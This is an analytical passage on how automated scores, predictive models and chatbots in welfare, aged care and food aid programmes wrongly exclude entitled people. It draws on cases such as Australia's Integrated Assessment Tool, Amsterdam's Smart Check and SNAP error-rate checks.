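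Those rates show how much the outcome depends on the search. If a state has 1,000 members, its software clears 600, and 75% of the other 400 fail to report properly, the state marks 300 people as noncompliant. If better data let the software clear 900, the state marks 75. Members are treated much better in the second case, though the rule and the form are the same.

But automatic checks help least where there is the least data, and even a good search leaves some people unmatched, including those who have no code. Evidence from Arkansas gives some idea of who they might be. Ben Sommers, a health economist at Harvard, and his colleagues studied members aged 30 to 49, who had to comply there in 2018. They found that 97% already met the requirement or should have been exempt, while 18,000 people lost their insurance between July and December. Employment did not meaningfully rise. Arkansas's rules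 differed from the 2027 rules, and Nebraska's simple declaration may protect people better, so the 97% figure does not carry over directly. Still, the finding makes it unlikely that most of the people in Nebraska who sent nothing back were healthy and idle.

On 13 November 2026 CMS allowed states to wait until the end of June 2027 before refusing applicants or ending anyone's cover because of the work requirement. States must still begin assessing people on 1 January. They have until 11 December to decide whether to delay, according to Galewitz (2026), in *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*. Congressional Democrats plan to vote in January to repeal the requirement, but the president could veto the repeal.

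Unlike Nebraska, a state that takes the extra time will have a list of people its system would have turned away, all still insured and most reachable by telephone. Before any of them loses coverage, it can call a few hundred to ask about their health and work and estimate how many frail people its codes have missed.

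## Needs scores and triage levels

A state that searches Medicaid claims for frailty codes needs only a yes or a no, but services that help older and disabled people at home have to decide how much help each person gets. Many use a score, which software converts into a level and then into a budget or a place in a queue.

### From answers to a level

Suppose a simple scale covers washing, dressing, cooking and walking. For each task, the assessor gives 0 points to someone who manages alone, 1 to someone who needs some help and 2 to someone who cannot do it at all. The scale allows 81 different sets of answers, but these produce only nine totals and three budgets:

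| Total points | Sets of answers | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 15 | Low |
| 3–5 | 51 | Middle |
| 6–8 | 15 | High |

A man who cannot wash or dress himself but cooks and walks easily scores 4, as does a woman who needs a little help with all four tasks. He needs somebody every morning and she might prefer two long visits a week, but they get the same money. Near a cut-off, people in almost the same situation can get different amounts. If two assessors disagree about whether someone with 5 points needs a little more help with dressing, her budget depends on whose assessment is used.

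Other facts are never scored. A woman with dementia may score 0 because she can do all four tasks, even though she left the gas on twice last month. Her assessor can write this in the notes, but the software adds up only the points. Here the fact is in the file and the formula does not use it, whereas in the Universal Credit cases the form had no question about the missing fact. An official who reads the notes could act on them if the rules let him replace the result.

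### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

On 1 November 2025 Australia launched Support at Home, a programme that pays for care so that older people can stay in their own homes. It has eight levels of ongoing help, each with a quarterly budget (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Support at Home program*, 2025). At launch, these budgets ranged from about $2,700 at level 1 to about $19,500 at level 8.

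Assessors record a person's circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that contains 11 established clinical tests, including tests of memory and mobility. An algorithm then assigns the level under section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. The health department says it does not use AI for these assessments.

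*Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of files that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, describes the algorithm's three layers. The first covers what a person can do. The second covers how well someone else, such as a husband, already meets her needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make her care more complicated than that of others with the same abilities and help. The published rules set out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations, formulas that statisticians fit to past cases to estimate how much each factor should count.

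The order of the layers may matter, as the order of the tests did in Michigan. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who oversees the aged care system, objects in *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) that physical ability counts for too much at the start. A woman with dementia who can physically shower may count as independent, though she is not safe alone, and the software may steer her towards a low level before it considers her dementia. The Inspector-General relies on media coverage and accounts from older people, families and providers, so she cannot say how often this happens.

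She also objects that the algorithm sets a budget directly from a person's condition, without anyone first working out which services the person needs and what they cost. The person may then have to cut their care to fit the budget. Some assessments take place by telephone, so the assessor has little chance to notice a loose rug or an empty fridge.

The level sets the budget, and a separate algorithm sets the place in the queue by giving each person a priority category, with target waits from one month to seven or eight months. On 31 March 2026, 100,191 people were waiting for an ongoing place, down from 131,366 three months earlier. The median time from application to the start of ongoing services was 347 days. The Inspector-General doubts that the priority categories reflect cognitive impairment either. If they don't, the woman with dementia could wait too long for a budget that is too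 small.

### What the trial tested

In 2023 assessors completed 22,002 trial assessments in three months. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough for building a set of levels. Taylor Fry noticed that fewer than 3% of participants completed the depression scale or either of two incontinence scales, probably because assessors use those scales only when a person meets certain criteria. That saves time, but someone who hides her low mood at the first question may never reach the depression scale. Few participants took the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors of the tests' importance.

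The consultants reviewed the data but not the formula that the department later built from them. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before using it to determine anyone's funding. Their review did not cover whether the system could work without a human decision-maker.

Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the tool's 11 tests has its own error rate, and that the errors compound when the software combines them. Errors in opposite directions can instead cancel out in a total, but a person close to a cut-off can still end up on the wrong side of it. The article's more serious objection is that experts estimated from people's answers how much support those people would need, and no study shows how well the results predict the services people use or how they fare.

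### How assessors lost the override

According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate hearing was told that officials decided to remove assessors' ability to override results in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, about 18 months before the launch. HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had expected to be able to apply their clinical judgement to the results. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the finished system a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended.

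The department published the change in a new manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the launch. Assessors may now override the result only to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care. They may not move anyone from level 3 to level 4. The software still has an override function that prompts for a reason, but the department planned to monitor its use and raise any breach of the guidance with the assessors' employers. The manual makes no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, for whom the department recommends culturally appropriate tests.

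Officials said that Section 81-10 prescribes the criteria for each level, so nobody has the power to approve a different level. This explains why assessors cannot depart from the result, but the government wrote the rules and could have included an exception.

People who disagree with their level can ask the department to reconsider it within 28 days. Officials received 989 requests in the first five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25, according to David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, an opposition politician's page that quotes figures from a Senate hearing. That is about 14 times as many per month. The rise does not measure how much worse the decisions became, because a new programme always brings confusion and people now have no other way to question a level.

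Aged Care Guide gives results for 541 review requests. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those they decided. Another 102 requests had no legal standing, and applicants withdrew 215, some perhaps because they had obtained a new assessment and others because they had given up. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong level, so the error rate for all decisions is probably far lower than 59%. Reviewers presumably have to apply section 81-10 too, so they can correct a wrong answer but cannot help the woman whose answers are all accurate and whose danger appears only in the notes.

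### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the exceptional cases

Senators kept raising individual cases. Paul Scarr told the Senate about a person with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that gradually paralyses the body, who had sought more support (Scarr, in *Senate Speech*). The government later created an urgent pathway for people with that disease, but people with other rare conditions will need separate pathways.

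On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to return decisions about levels to human assessors. The same day the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a narrower change that would let assessment organisations refer a case to the head of the department if the tool had not captured a person's needs. Critics were not satisfied, as the headline of SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) indicates. The Inspector-General thought the minister's change fell well short of letting clinicians override a result.

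On 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office had vouched for Robodebt's calculations in 2017, published a report on the tool. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The law still did not let assessors replace a result, and the public could not tell how answers led to a level. The department had also not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, one to explain and publish the rules of automated systems and the other to have a body audit them.

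Officials had known that they could publish the algorithm. According to an email from 19 October 2025, independent experts could examine it because it was "not a black box model". The Ombudsman nevertheless said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce a person's level. If they can, anyone could enter test households and see where the cut-offs fall.

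The department defended its preparation by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Aged Care Guide reports that it emerged in a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the launch. Both accounts can be true, because the 2023 trial tested the questions and collected data, and the binding level came later.

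The Ombudsman did not test whether the levels were clinically right or estimate how often they were wrong, so he can show that people had no adequate remedy but not how many needed one. He recommended a law allowing the officials who approve care to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower route.

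In November a Senate committee went further in an interim report, calling for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. It blamed flawed scoring for delays that push people into hospitals or residential care too early. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, adds that an override would not fix the scoring. People whose assessors did not notice a problem, or were too busy to challenge the score, would still get the wrong level.

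### Two earlier scores in the United States

Arkansas had a similar dispute over home care for disabled people on Medicaid. Until 2016, nurses set the number of hours using their judgement. Software then began to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours, based on about 60 of their answers and symptoms. The journalist Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved. He also reported that an assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee.

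Lawyers for the recipients also found that the software's code handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people incorrect hours, mostly too few. That was an error in the rule that a programmer could correct, whereas the amputee's case was a fault in the schema, because the truthful answer to a question about foot problems hid a greater need. A judge struck the system down in 2018 because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it. Arkansas switched in 2019 to another assessment, with standard times for each care task, and some of the people who lost their eligibility then sued over the notices they had received.

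American cities and counties used a different score to ration housing. The VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that the consultancy OrgCode and the charity Community Solutions introduced in 2013, asks homeless people mostly yes/no questions on topics such as health, drug use and visits to emergency departments. A single adult could score up to 17 points. The guidance recommended considering those who scored 8 or more for permanent housing with support and those who scored 4 to 7 for temporary help with rent. It recommended no housing programme for those who scored lower.

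Wilkey and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinated Entry Systems*, analysed scores from communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington. Although everyone was asked the same questions and scored the same way, Black, Indigenous and other people of colour received lower scores on average than white people, and so lower priority for housing. The analysis does not establish why. People may be reluctant to tell a stranger about drug use or mental illness, especially if disclosing it has harmed them before. Answers about emergency visits also depend on how readily somebody seeks treatment, as Medicaid claims do.

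At the end of 2020, OrgCode announced that it would phase out the tool. Some communities have since written their own questionnaires, and Allegheny County in Pennsylvania replaced the tool with a model trained on past data.

### Consistency and judgement

The Australian government argues that a fixed rule gives people with similar needs the same funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. Past uses of discretion give this argument some support. For example, Dutch officials once gave girls smaller student grants because the girls could sew. Letting assessors override the rule may also favour people with persistent children or a sympathetic assessor. Because the budget is limited, money an assessor adds for one client is not available to someone else in the queue.

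But consistency does not help the woman who leaves the gas on. The Inspector-General points out that Australia lets clinicians decide who gets publicly funded help in other parts of its health system. She also estimates that residential care costs taxpayers about $123,000 per person a year, compared with about $30,000 for support at home, so a level that is too low can be expensive for the government too.

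Assessors who cannot override a level can still adjust an answer to reach the one they think is right, and no published figure shows how often they do. If many do, the government loses the consistency it wanted and its data become less reliable. With an open override, the assessor's reason is at least recorded.

Research on how officials use overrides comes mainly from other fields. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County where a technical fault had made the computer display some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the computer when its score was wrong, even though departing from it could require a supervisor's approval. But in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Albright (2019) found that judges departed from the recommended lenient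 treatment more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate score.

The two studies suggest that overrides can correct a computer's errors but can also bring in prejudice. Neither study concerns home care, where the assessor has met the client and usually decides how much help to give, not whether to punish. Australia may already have better evidence, because assessors had more freedom to override before November 2025. If the department kept their reasons, it could have independent clinicians reassess a sample of the clients whose results were overridden, without seeing the computer's result or the assessor's. That would show whether assessors moved people towards the right level, and whether they did so equally for people of different backgrounds.

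The government expects to open its route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. If it follows the minister's plan, assessment organisations will start the process and the department will decide. These organisations hold five-year contracts with the department, worth $1.5 billion in total according to the national audit office (ANAO) page *Aged care single assessment system*. They may hesitate to send many cases to the department, since it is their client and already monitors their overrides. An older person who disagrees with her assessor would still need the ordinary review. The government has also commissioned an independent review of the level and priority algorithms, and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

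## What predictive and language models change

An agency that replaces a points score with a trained model, as Allegheny County did for housing, no longer has to decide how many points each answer is worth. Developers give software the records of earlier claimants, each with inputs (stored facts about the person) and an outcome, such as "went into residential care". The software finds the weighting of the inputs that best predicts the outcome and applies it to new people.

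### How a schema gets into a model

A predictive model's inputs are the fields the agency already stores. In the earlier example, ten of the 200 households coded "over the income limit" were entitled through a status missing from the form. If no other field is linked to that status, a perfectly trained model would give each of the 200 a 5% chance of being entitled, which is correct for the group but does not identify the ten. A model can sometimes make up for the missing question when another field is linked to the answer. If most of the ten live near the same hostel and the system stores postcodes, the model will raise their scores, but also those of neighbours who do not qualify.

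The outcome must also be one that somebody has recorded. Agencies seldom have a reliable record of who was entitled or who needed help, so developers choose a substitute, such as what an official decided or what a patient's care cost. If officials used to refuse care leavers by mistake, those refusals count as correct answers, and the model scores as more accurate when it repeats them.

Finally, the training data contain only people who have a record. The claimant who gave up at the bank question is not among them, so a model cannot learn from her case. Testing will not reveal the gap either, because developers usually test a model on records held back from the same collection. Other people may appear too often, as in the Dutch childcare scandal, where the authority trained its risk models partly on a list of people it already suspected.

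### Cost as a stand-in for need

American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses, and many use commercial software to find them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product at one large academic hospital, using the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

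The software used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred others in the upper part of the range to their doctors, who could enrol them.

The score predicted cost equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score, because they cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including poorer access to care, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients. In a simulation, they replaced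 healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained new models on the same inputs and changed only the outcome they predicted. The top 3% of patients by score was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Letting doctors choose who entered the programme made little difference. Of the patients who entered, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

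After seeing the results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to test a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, which used the algorithm, the day after the study appeared. They told the company to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. A federal rule now bans discrimination by AI tools that support clinical decisions, and providers had to comply by May 2025. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025) warn in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination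 compliance in the affordable care act* that political uncertainty about enforcement makes long-term planning difficult.

Researchers have also looked for quicker ways to spot a badly chosen outcome. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity on the same problem and reports that records of 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased of three outcomes. Such a method can only compare outcomes already in the data. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, so, like Medicaid's frailty codes, it misses people no doctor has diagnosed. Everyone in the hospital study had insurance and a primary care doctor.

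### Predicting who is poor

Many low- and middle-income countries choose who gets cash assistance with a *proxy means test*, a formula that predicts a household's consumption from things an official can check, such as its size, its roof and whether it owns a fridge. Statisticians fit the formula to a survey in which people reported their consumption, so errors in those reports become part of the formula.

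Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024), in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, measured the effect with data from an experiment in Tanzania. Researchers had randomly assigned about 4,000 households to report their consumption either in diaries, which are more accurate, or from memory. People in large households tended to forget or not know what the others had consumed, so their households looked poorer than they were.

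A model trained on the remembered figures therefore exaggerates the poverty of large households and is less likely to select small households with the same real consumption. On the same test households, it predicted a poverty rate of 53%, while a model trained on diaries predicted 39%. The memory model left out fewer poor households because it classed so many as poor, so an audit that counted only exclusion errors would have favored it. But with a fixed budget, each selected household received less. When the researchers gave more weight to money that reached the very poorest, the memory model did worse, and the losses that such an audit would miss fell mostly on small households.

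The season of the survey also mattered. Dietrich and colleagues trained one model on interviews from Malawi's harvest months and another on interviews from its lean months. The models gave different results for 16% of smaller households and 5% of larger ones. Applicants are unlikely to discover any of this. The researchers looked at ten public cash programmes in East Africa that used proxy means tests and found only one that had published its full weights.

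Proxy means tests require someone to visit or question every household. Mobile phone records are a cheaper source of data. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues compared the two approaches in southern Bangladesh and in Togo in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (2025). In Bangladesh they surveyed the consumption of 5,006 households and, with consent, matched the answers to phone records. They also asked groups of residents to rank their neighbours by need. The table shows how many of the poorest households each method would have left out.

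| Method | Bangladesh, poorest 21% | Togo, poorest 29% |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 48% | 37% |
| Phone records | 68% | 50% |
| Ranking by the community | 74% | not tested |
| Random choice | 79% | 71% |

These exclusion errors are measured against a quota, since no law entitled the poorest 21% to the money. In Bangladesh, even the best method missed almost half of this group. The proxy means test was probably close to the best such a formula can do, because the researchers fitted it with modern methods and let it use variables that applicants could easily misreport.

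The phone model used 1,578 measures of each person's phone use, including calls, data and movements between phone masts. Almost no two people can have had identical records, so the minimum number of errors due to mixed cells was close to zero. The model still missed two thirds of the poorest households. When almost everyone is alone in a cell, no earlier case matches a new person exactly. The prediction then has to be based on people with similar phone records, and a habit such as how often somebody tops up a phone is weak evidence of what their family eats.

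In Bangladesh, 6% of households had no usable phone record, because they gave no number, withheld consent or gave a number that the operators could not match. Aiken and colleagues put these households last in the queue by default, which has serious consequences for a poor family. Households without a phone were no poorer than others in this area, but that may not be true elsewhere. The Togo survey included only households whose numbers matched, so its 50% figure leaves out the people a phone-based scheme is most likely to miss.

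Cheap screening leaves more money for recipients. In Bangladesh, a budget of about $5 million would have provided $236 to each household chosen using phone records, compared with $229 under the proxy means test. The extra $7 did not make up for the additional errors. In Togo, where the survey cost more per household and the phone model was more accurate, phone records did slightly better. This comparison adds up the benefit to everyone, so slightly larger payments to the households reached can outweigh the loss to those left out.

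### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Agencies also use models to choose which applications to investigate. Amsterdam tried to build one for social assistance that would flag fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of the cases it flagged. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes the attempt. The city gave the newsroom its code and documents and ran tests for it.

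The model, Smart Check, calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background. A flag did not stop a payment, but an investigator could then ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city trained the model on past investigations. Officials had labeled more than half of those cases "worth investigating", while the ordinary process flagged only about 7% of recipients. The city admitted that this label was subjective.

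Officials tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022, which investigators then checked without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. By another measure, it was less fair to Dutch applicants, because 39.6% of those it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33.3% of the others it flagged. When groups differ in how often their applications contain mistakes, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise both measures. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because an unjustified investigation is a burden.

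To narrow the gap between nationalities, the city gave some training cases more weight than others, such as applicants with non-Western nationalities whom officials had cleared. The gap almost disappeared. Between June and August 2023, the city used the new version on every incoming application. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The number of investigations mostly rose, and they found mistakes about as often as before. The city shelved the project that November.

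Lighthouse Reports thinks the excess investigations came from a cut-off that was too low, which the city could have raised. It has no explanation for the reversed bias. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that Rotterdam could have found the biases in its own fraud score beforehand by scrutinising the categories in it. Amsterdam's experience suggests that this is worth doing but not sufficient. The city had left out the sensitive fields and tested for their effects, and the model still behaved differently with new applicants. Its tests also concerned only wrongful investigations. If somebody entitled to help withdrew the application when an investigator asked for bank statements, the city might have counted the case as a success.

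### Chatbots and document readers

Agencies can use language models earlier, while the record is still being made. A chatbot can talk to a claimant and fill in the form, and a document reader can turn a payslip into entries. In both cases the model converts free text into the same closed fields.

The woman who shares her father's care with her brother could only answer yes or no. A chatbot could let her explain, ask whether her brother also claims, and tell her how the law defines a main carer. She might then give the correct answer instead of guessing. The chatbot could also identify a status the form doesn't ask about, such as time in a hostel, if she mentioned it.

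The alternative to a chatbot is often worse than a form. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) analyses a lawsuit over food aid in Missouri, where applicants had to complete an interview and many could not get through to the call centre. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and nearly half of all refusals were procedural. A chatbot that collected the same information at any hour might have spared some of these people a refusal, if the state had accepted the conversation as an interview.

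But when the conversation ends, the software still accepts only yes or no. Developers commonly restrict a model's output to the permitted values so that the next program can read it, which makes the entry valid but not necessarily true. Even a model that interpreted the woman's message perfectly would have to choose, and it might enter "no" as the nearest code. On a paper form she would have seen that neither answer fitted, and she might have telephoned or written in the margin. Now she has explained everything and reasonably believes that the agency knows, but her file shows a complete form with no sign that the answer was in doubt.

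Software that reads documents can make the same kind of mistake. If a payslip includes three months' back pay and the only field is "monthly income", the software may enter the total. An official who looks only at that field will see high earnings and may refuse the claim. Software that checks legal reasoning could then confirm that the refusal follows from the entry without detecting that the entry is misleading.

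A better design would let the model answer "none of these fits" and would store the claimant's own words beside the code. Like an "other" box, that answer is useful only if it reaches an official who can override the system. The claimant should also be able to see and correct the final entries before submitting them. The stored conversation would then give auditors a description of the person that has not been reduced to the system's categories, which a form does not provide.

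Daw and colleagues argue that agencies should monitor the performance of the whole system instead of relying on appeals, and they cite an audit of chatbots for unemployment insurance as related work. To detect exclusion, such an audit would have to compare what claimants meant with what the chatbot entered, because a chatbot could answer every question about the rules correctly and still choose the wrong code.

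### Checking food aid before payment

Agencies can also use language models to check cases that officials have already decided. SNAP, the US federal food aid programme for low-income households, gives states a strong reason to try this. From October 2027, a state whose *payment error rate* is 6% or more must pay at least 5% of the cost of benefits. The rate is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of benefits paid.

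*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated three ways for experienced staff to check cases before the first payment. In the first, a risk model ranks the cases and staff search the riskiest for errors. In the second, a language model compares the documents with the entries and flags specific discrepancies. The third combines the flags with the risk scores. The study used federal quality reviews from 2022 to 2024, in which auditors re-examined a random sample of SNAP households and recorded the cause of each error.

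The simulation generated flags at random from errors that auditors had found, instead of using a language model. It assumed that AI would catch 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that 80% of its flags would be right. Simulated reviewers needed five minutes to check a flag and corrected 80% of the real errors. An ordinary search of one part of a case, such as earned income, took ten minutes and succeeded half the time.

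Of the 48 mainland states and Washington, D.C., 27 started at or above 6%. The combined method brought 26 of them below that threshold, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone brought the rate below 6%, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time.

Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions. Under them, a reviewer corrects 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 errors per flag, or about one error every eight minutes. If one in ten ordinary searches covers a part with an error, an invented figure, a reviewer needs 10 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 200 minutes to correct one. When Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, the combined method remained cheaper than risk scores in most places. The result for AI alone varied much more, from 14 to 27 jurisdictions depending on which kinds of error it could detect.

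The simulation assumes that AI cannot detect income that an applicant never reported, because nothing in the file points to it. For the same reason, AI would not detect some flaws in the form itself. If a form does not ask about a cost that would raise a family's benefit, and the family does not mention it, the documents and entries agree, so the model has nothing to flag.

The reviews sample only people who receive SNAP, so they miss the households that states wrongly refused. Daw and colleagues point out that official quality checks focus on payment errors and do not measure how many eligible households fail to complete an application. A state can therefore lower its error rate by losing people. Suppose 900 households with steady wages have an error rate of 4% and 100 with irregular work have a rate of 40%, and all receive the same benefit. The overall rate is 7.6%. If extra requests for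 documents drive away 50 of the households with irregular work, the rate falls to 5.9%, just below the threshold, even if all 50 were eligible.

Chohlas-Wood warns that incorrect flags could delay payments and lead to more requests for documents, and recommends that pilots measure both, along with access to the correct benefit. The simulation could not show whether a real model would find the errors or whether its flags would cause eligible people to lose food aid. A chatbot pilot could also measure how often the chatbot enters an ordinary code when no field fits. Officials would read a sample of conversations and fill in the fields without seeing the chatbot's entries, and could record that no field fits. Comparing the two sets of entries would reveal misfits that the agency's files conceal.

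## Why wrongly excluded people are missing from the records

The payment error rate for American food aid leaves out families who gave up halfway through the application, because auditors calculate it from households that receive the benefit. Other measures of accuracy usually have a similar gap because agencies calculate them from decisions. Many entitled people drop out before anyone decides their case, and others accept a wrong decision without complaint.

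### What each drop-out leaves behind

Someone who reads a web page and decides a benefit isn't meant for them leaves no file. Someone who gives up halfway may leave only an unfinished registration, which lacks the answers that would show whether they were entitled. Someone who misses an interview or deadline is recorded as denied on procedural grounds, and someone who is given too little help appears in the records as a success.

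When someone accepts a wrong refusal, their record shows the same reason code as a correct refusal and an expired appeal period. Saikkonen and Choroszewicz describe research by Palukka and colleagues on people in mental health rehabilitation who had to deal with public services online. Their experiences led them to distrust the administration and feel unreliable and insignificant. People who feel this way are probably unlikely to appeal.

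### How 20% becomes 0.5%

Suppose 10,000 people are entitled to a benefit and all of them open the form. Of these, 1,500 can't complete it and give up. The agency decides the other 8,500 claims, pays 8,000 people and wrongly refuses 500. Fifty of the 500 appeal, and 45 win.

| What somebody counts | Errors | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals | 45 | 8,500 decisions | 0.5% |
| All wrong refusals | 500 | 8,500 decisions | 5.9% |
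| Everyone wrongly left without help | 2,000 | 10,000 entitled people | 20% |

The agency knows only the error rate in the first row, and the true rate is almost 38 times as high. Even after the successful appeals, 1,955 people have no help. Most of them are the 1,500 who never submitted the form, and they are missing from both the error count and the total. The agency wrongly refused the other 455, who either did not appeal or lost their appeals. Reviewers who re-examined every decision perfectly would find all 500 wrong refusals but none of the 1,500, and would calculate an error rate of 5.9%.

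Real agencies also receive claims from people who don't qualify. If the agency in this example correctly refuses another 3,000 people, its apparent error rate falls to 0.4%, although nothing changes for entitled people. If 400 of the 8,000 people it pays receive less than they are legally entitled to, exclusion errors rise to 2,400, or 24%, but the apparent error rate stays the same.

The agency's count of successful appeals can also rise when fewer people are wrongly excluded. Suppose a shorter form cuts the number who give up from 1,500 to 1,000. The agency now decides 9,000 claims and, at the same error rate, wrongly refuses about 529 people. The number left without help falls from 2,000 to about 1,529, but successful appeals rise from 45 to about 48. A manager who watches only appeals would think the system had got slightly worse, and that making appeals harder had improved it.

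### Who drops out when claiming is hard

Economists have argued for decades about whether burdens keep out the right people. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that a tedious application puts off people who can earn good money in the time it takes, so the help goes to those who need it more. Behavioural economists have answered that poverty uses up attention, which would make the poorest people the most likely to fail to complete the application.

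Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, tested this on American disability benefits. The Social Security Administration closed 118 local offices, whose staff help people apply but do not decide who is disabled. The researchers compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later. After a closure, applications fell by 10% and new recipients by 16%, and the effect lasted at least two years.

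Because approvals fell by a larger percentage than applications, the people who stayed away were more likely to qualify than those who still applied. An average postal area lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 approvals a quarter, so nearly four in five of the missing applicants would have qualified, compared with about half of all applicants before. Some of the lost approvals may instead be for people who still applied but made a poor case without help.

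The closures discouraged people with little education and low earnings most. The extra burden seems small, as waits at neighbouring offices rose by an average of 4.8 minutes and the drive to the nearest open office grew by 10 minutes. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to crowding at the remaining offices and only 4% to distance.

*Take-up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports contrary evidence. The study covered about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who had Medicaid and so probably qualified for food aid, but did not receive it. It randomly divided them into three groups. The first got a letter saying that they probably qualified and giving the state's telephone number. The second got nearly the same letter, but with the number of a charity whose staff filled in the application with callers and helped them collect documents. The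 third got no letter.

Nine months later, 18% of the people whom the charity offered to help had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and 6% of those who got neither. Each additional enrolment cost about $20 with the letter alone and $60 with help. About a quarter of applications failed in all three groups, so help brought in more applicants but did not raise their success rate.

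The people who enrolled because of the letters were less needy than those who enrolled without one. They were less ill and received smaller benefits, which means they had higher incomes after deductions. They were also more likely to be white and to speak English as their first language. About 70% of the people who got a letter never called, and they appeared needier than those who did.

The two studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest. A letter brings in people who open their post and are willing to call, while closing an office loses people who depended on its staff. The studies also measure need differently. Their findings on medical severity are fairly close, since the office closures had their largest effect on people with moderately severe conditions, not the most severe. Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times what they saved, but that they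 are a net gain if only the most severely disabled people count as deserving.

This dispute matters for where an agency should spend a limited outreach budget, but not for whether it has made an exclusion error. A woman entitled to a small amount of food aid is wrongly excluded if she doesn't get it, even if her neighbour is poorer.

### The interview as a barrier

Applicants for American food aid normally have to complete an interview with a caseworker. In Los Angeles in 2018–2019, the county approved 43.5% of applications and refused 33.7% because the applicant had missed the interview, according to a chart in NBER's *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*. It refused another 8.3% because proof of income was missing, and only 6.5% because it had found the household ineligible.

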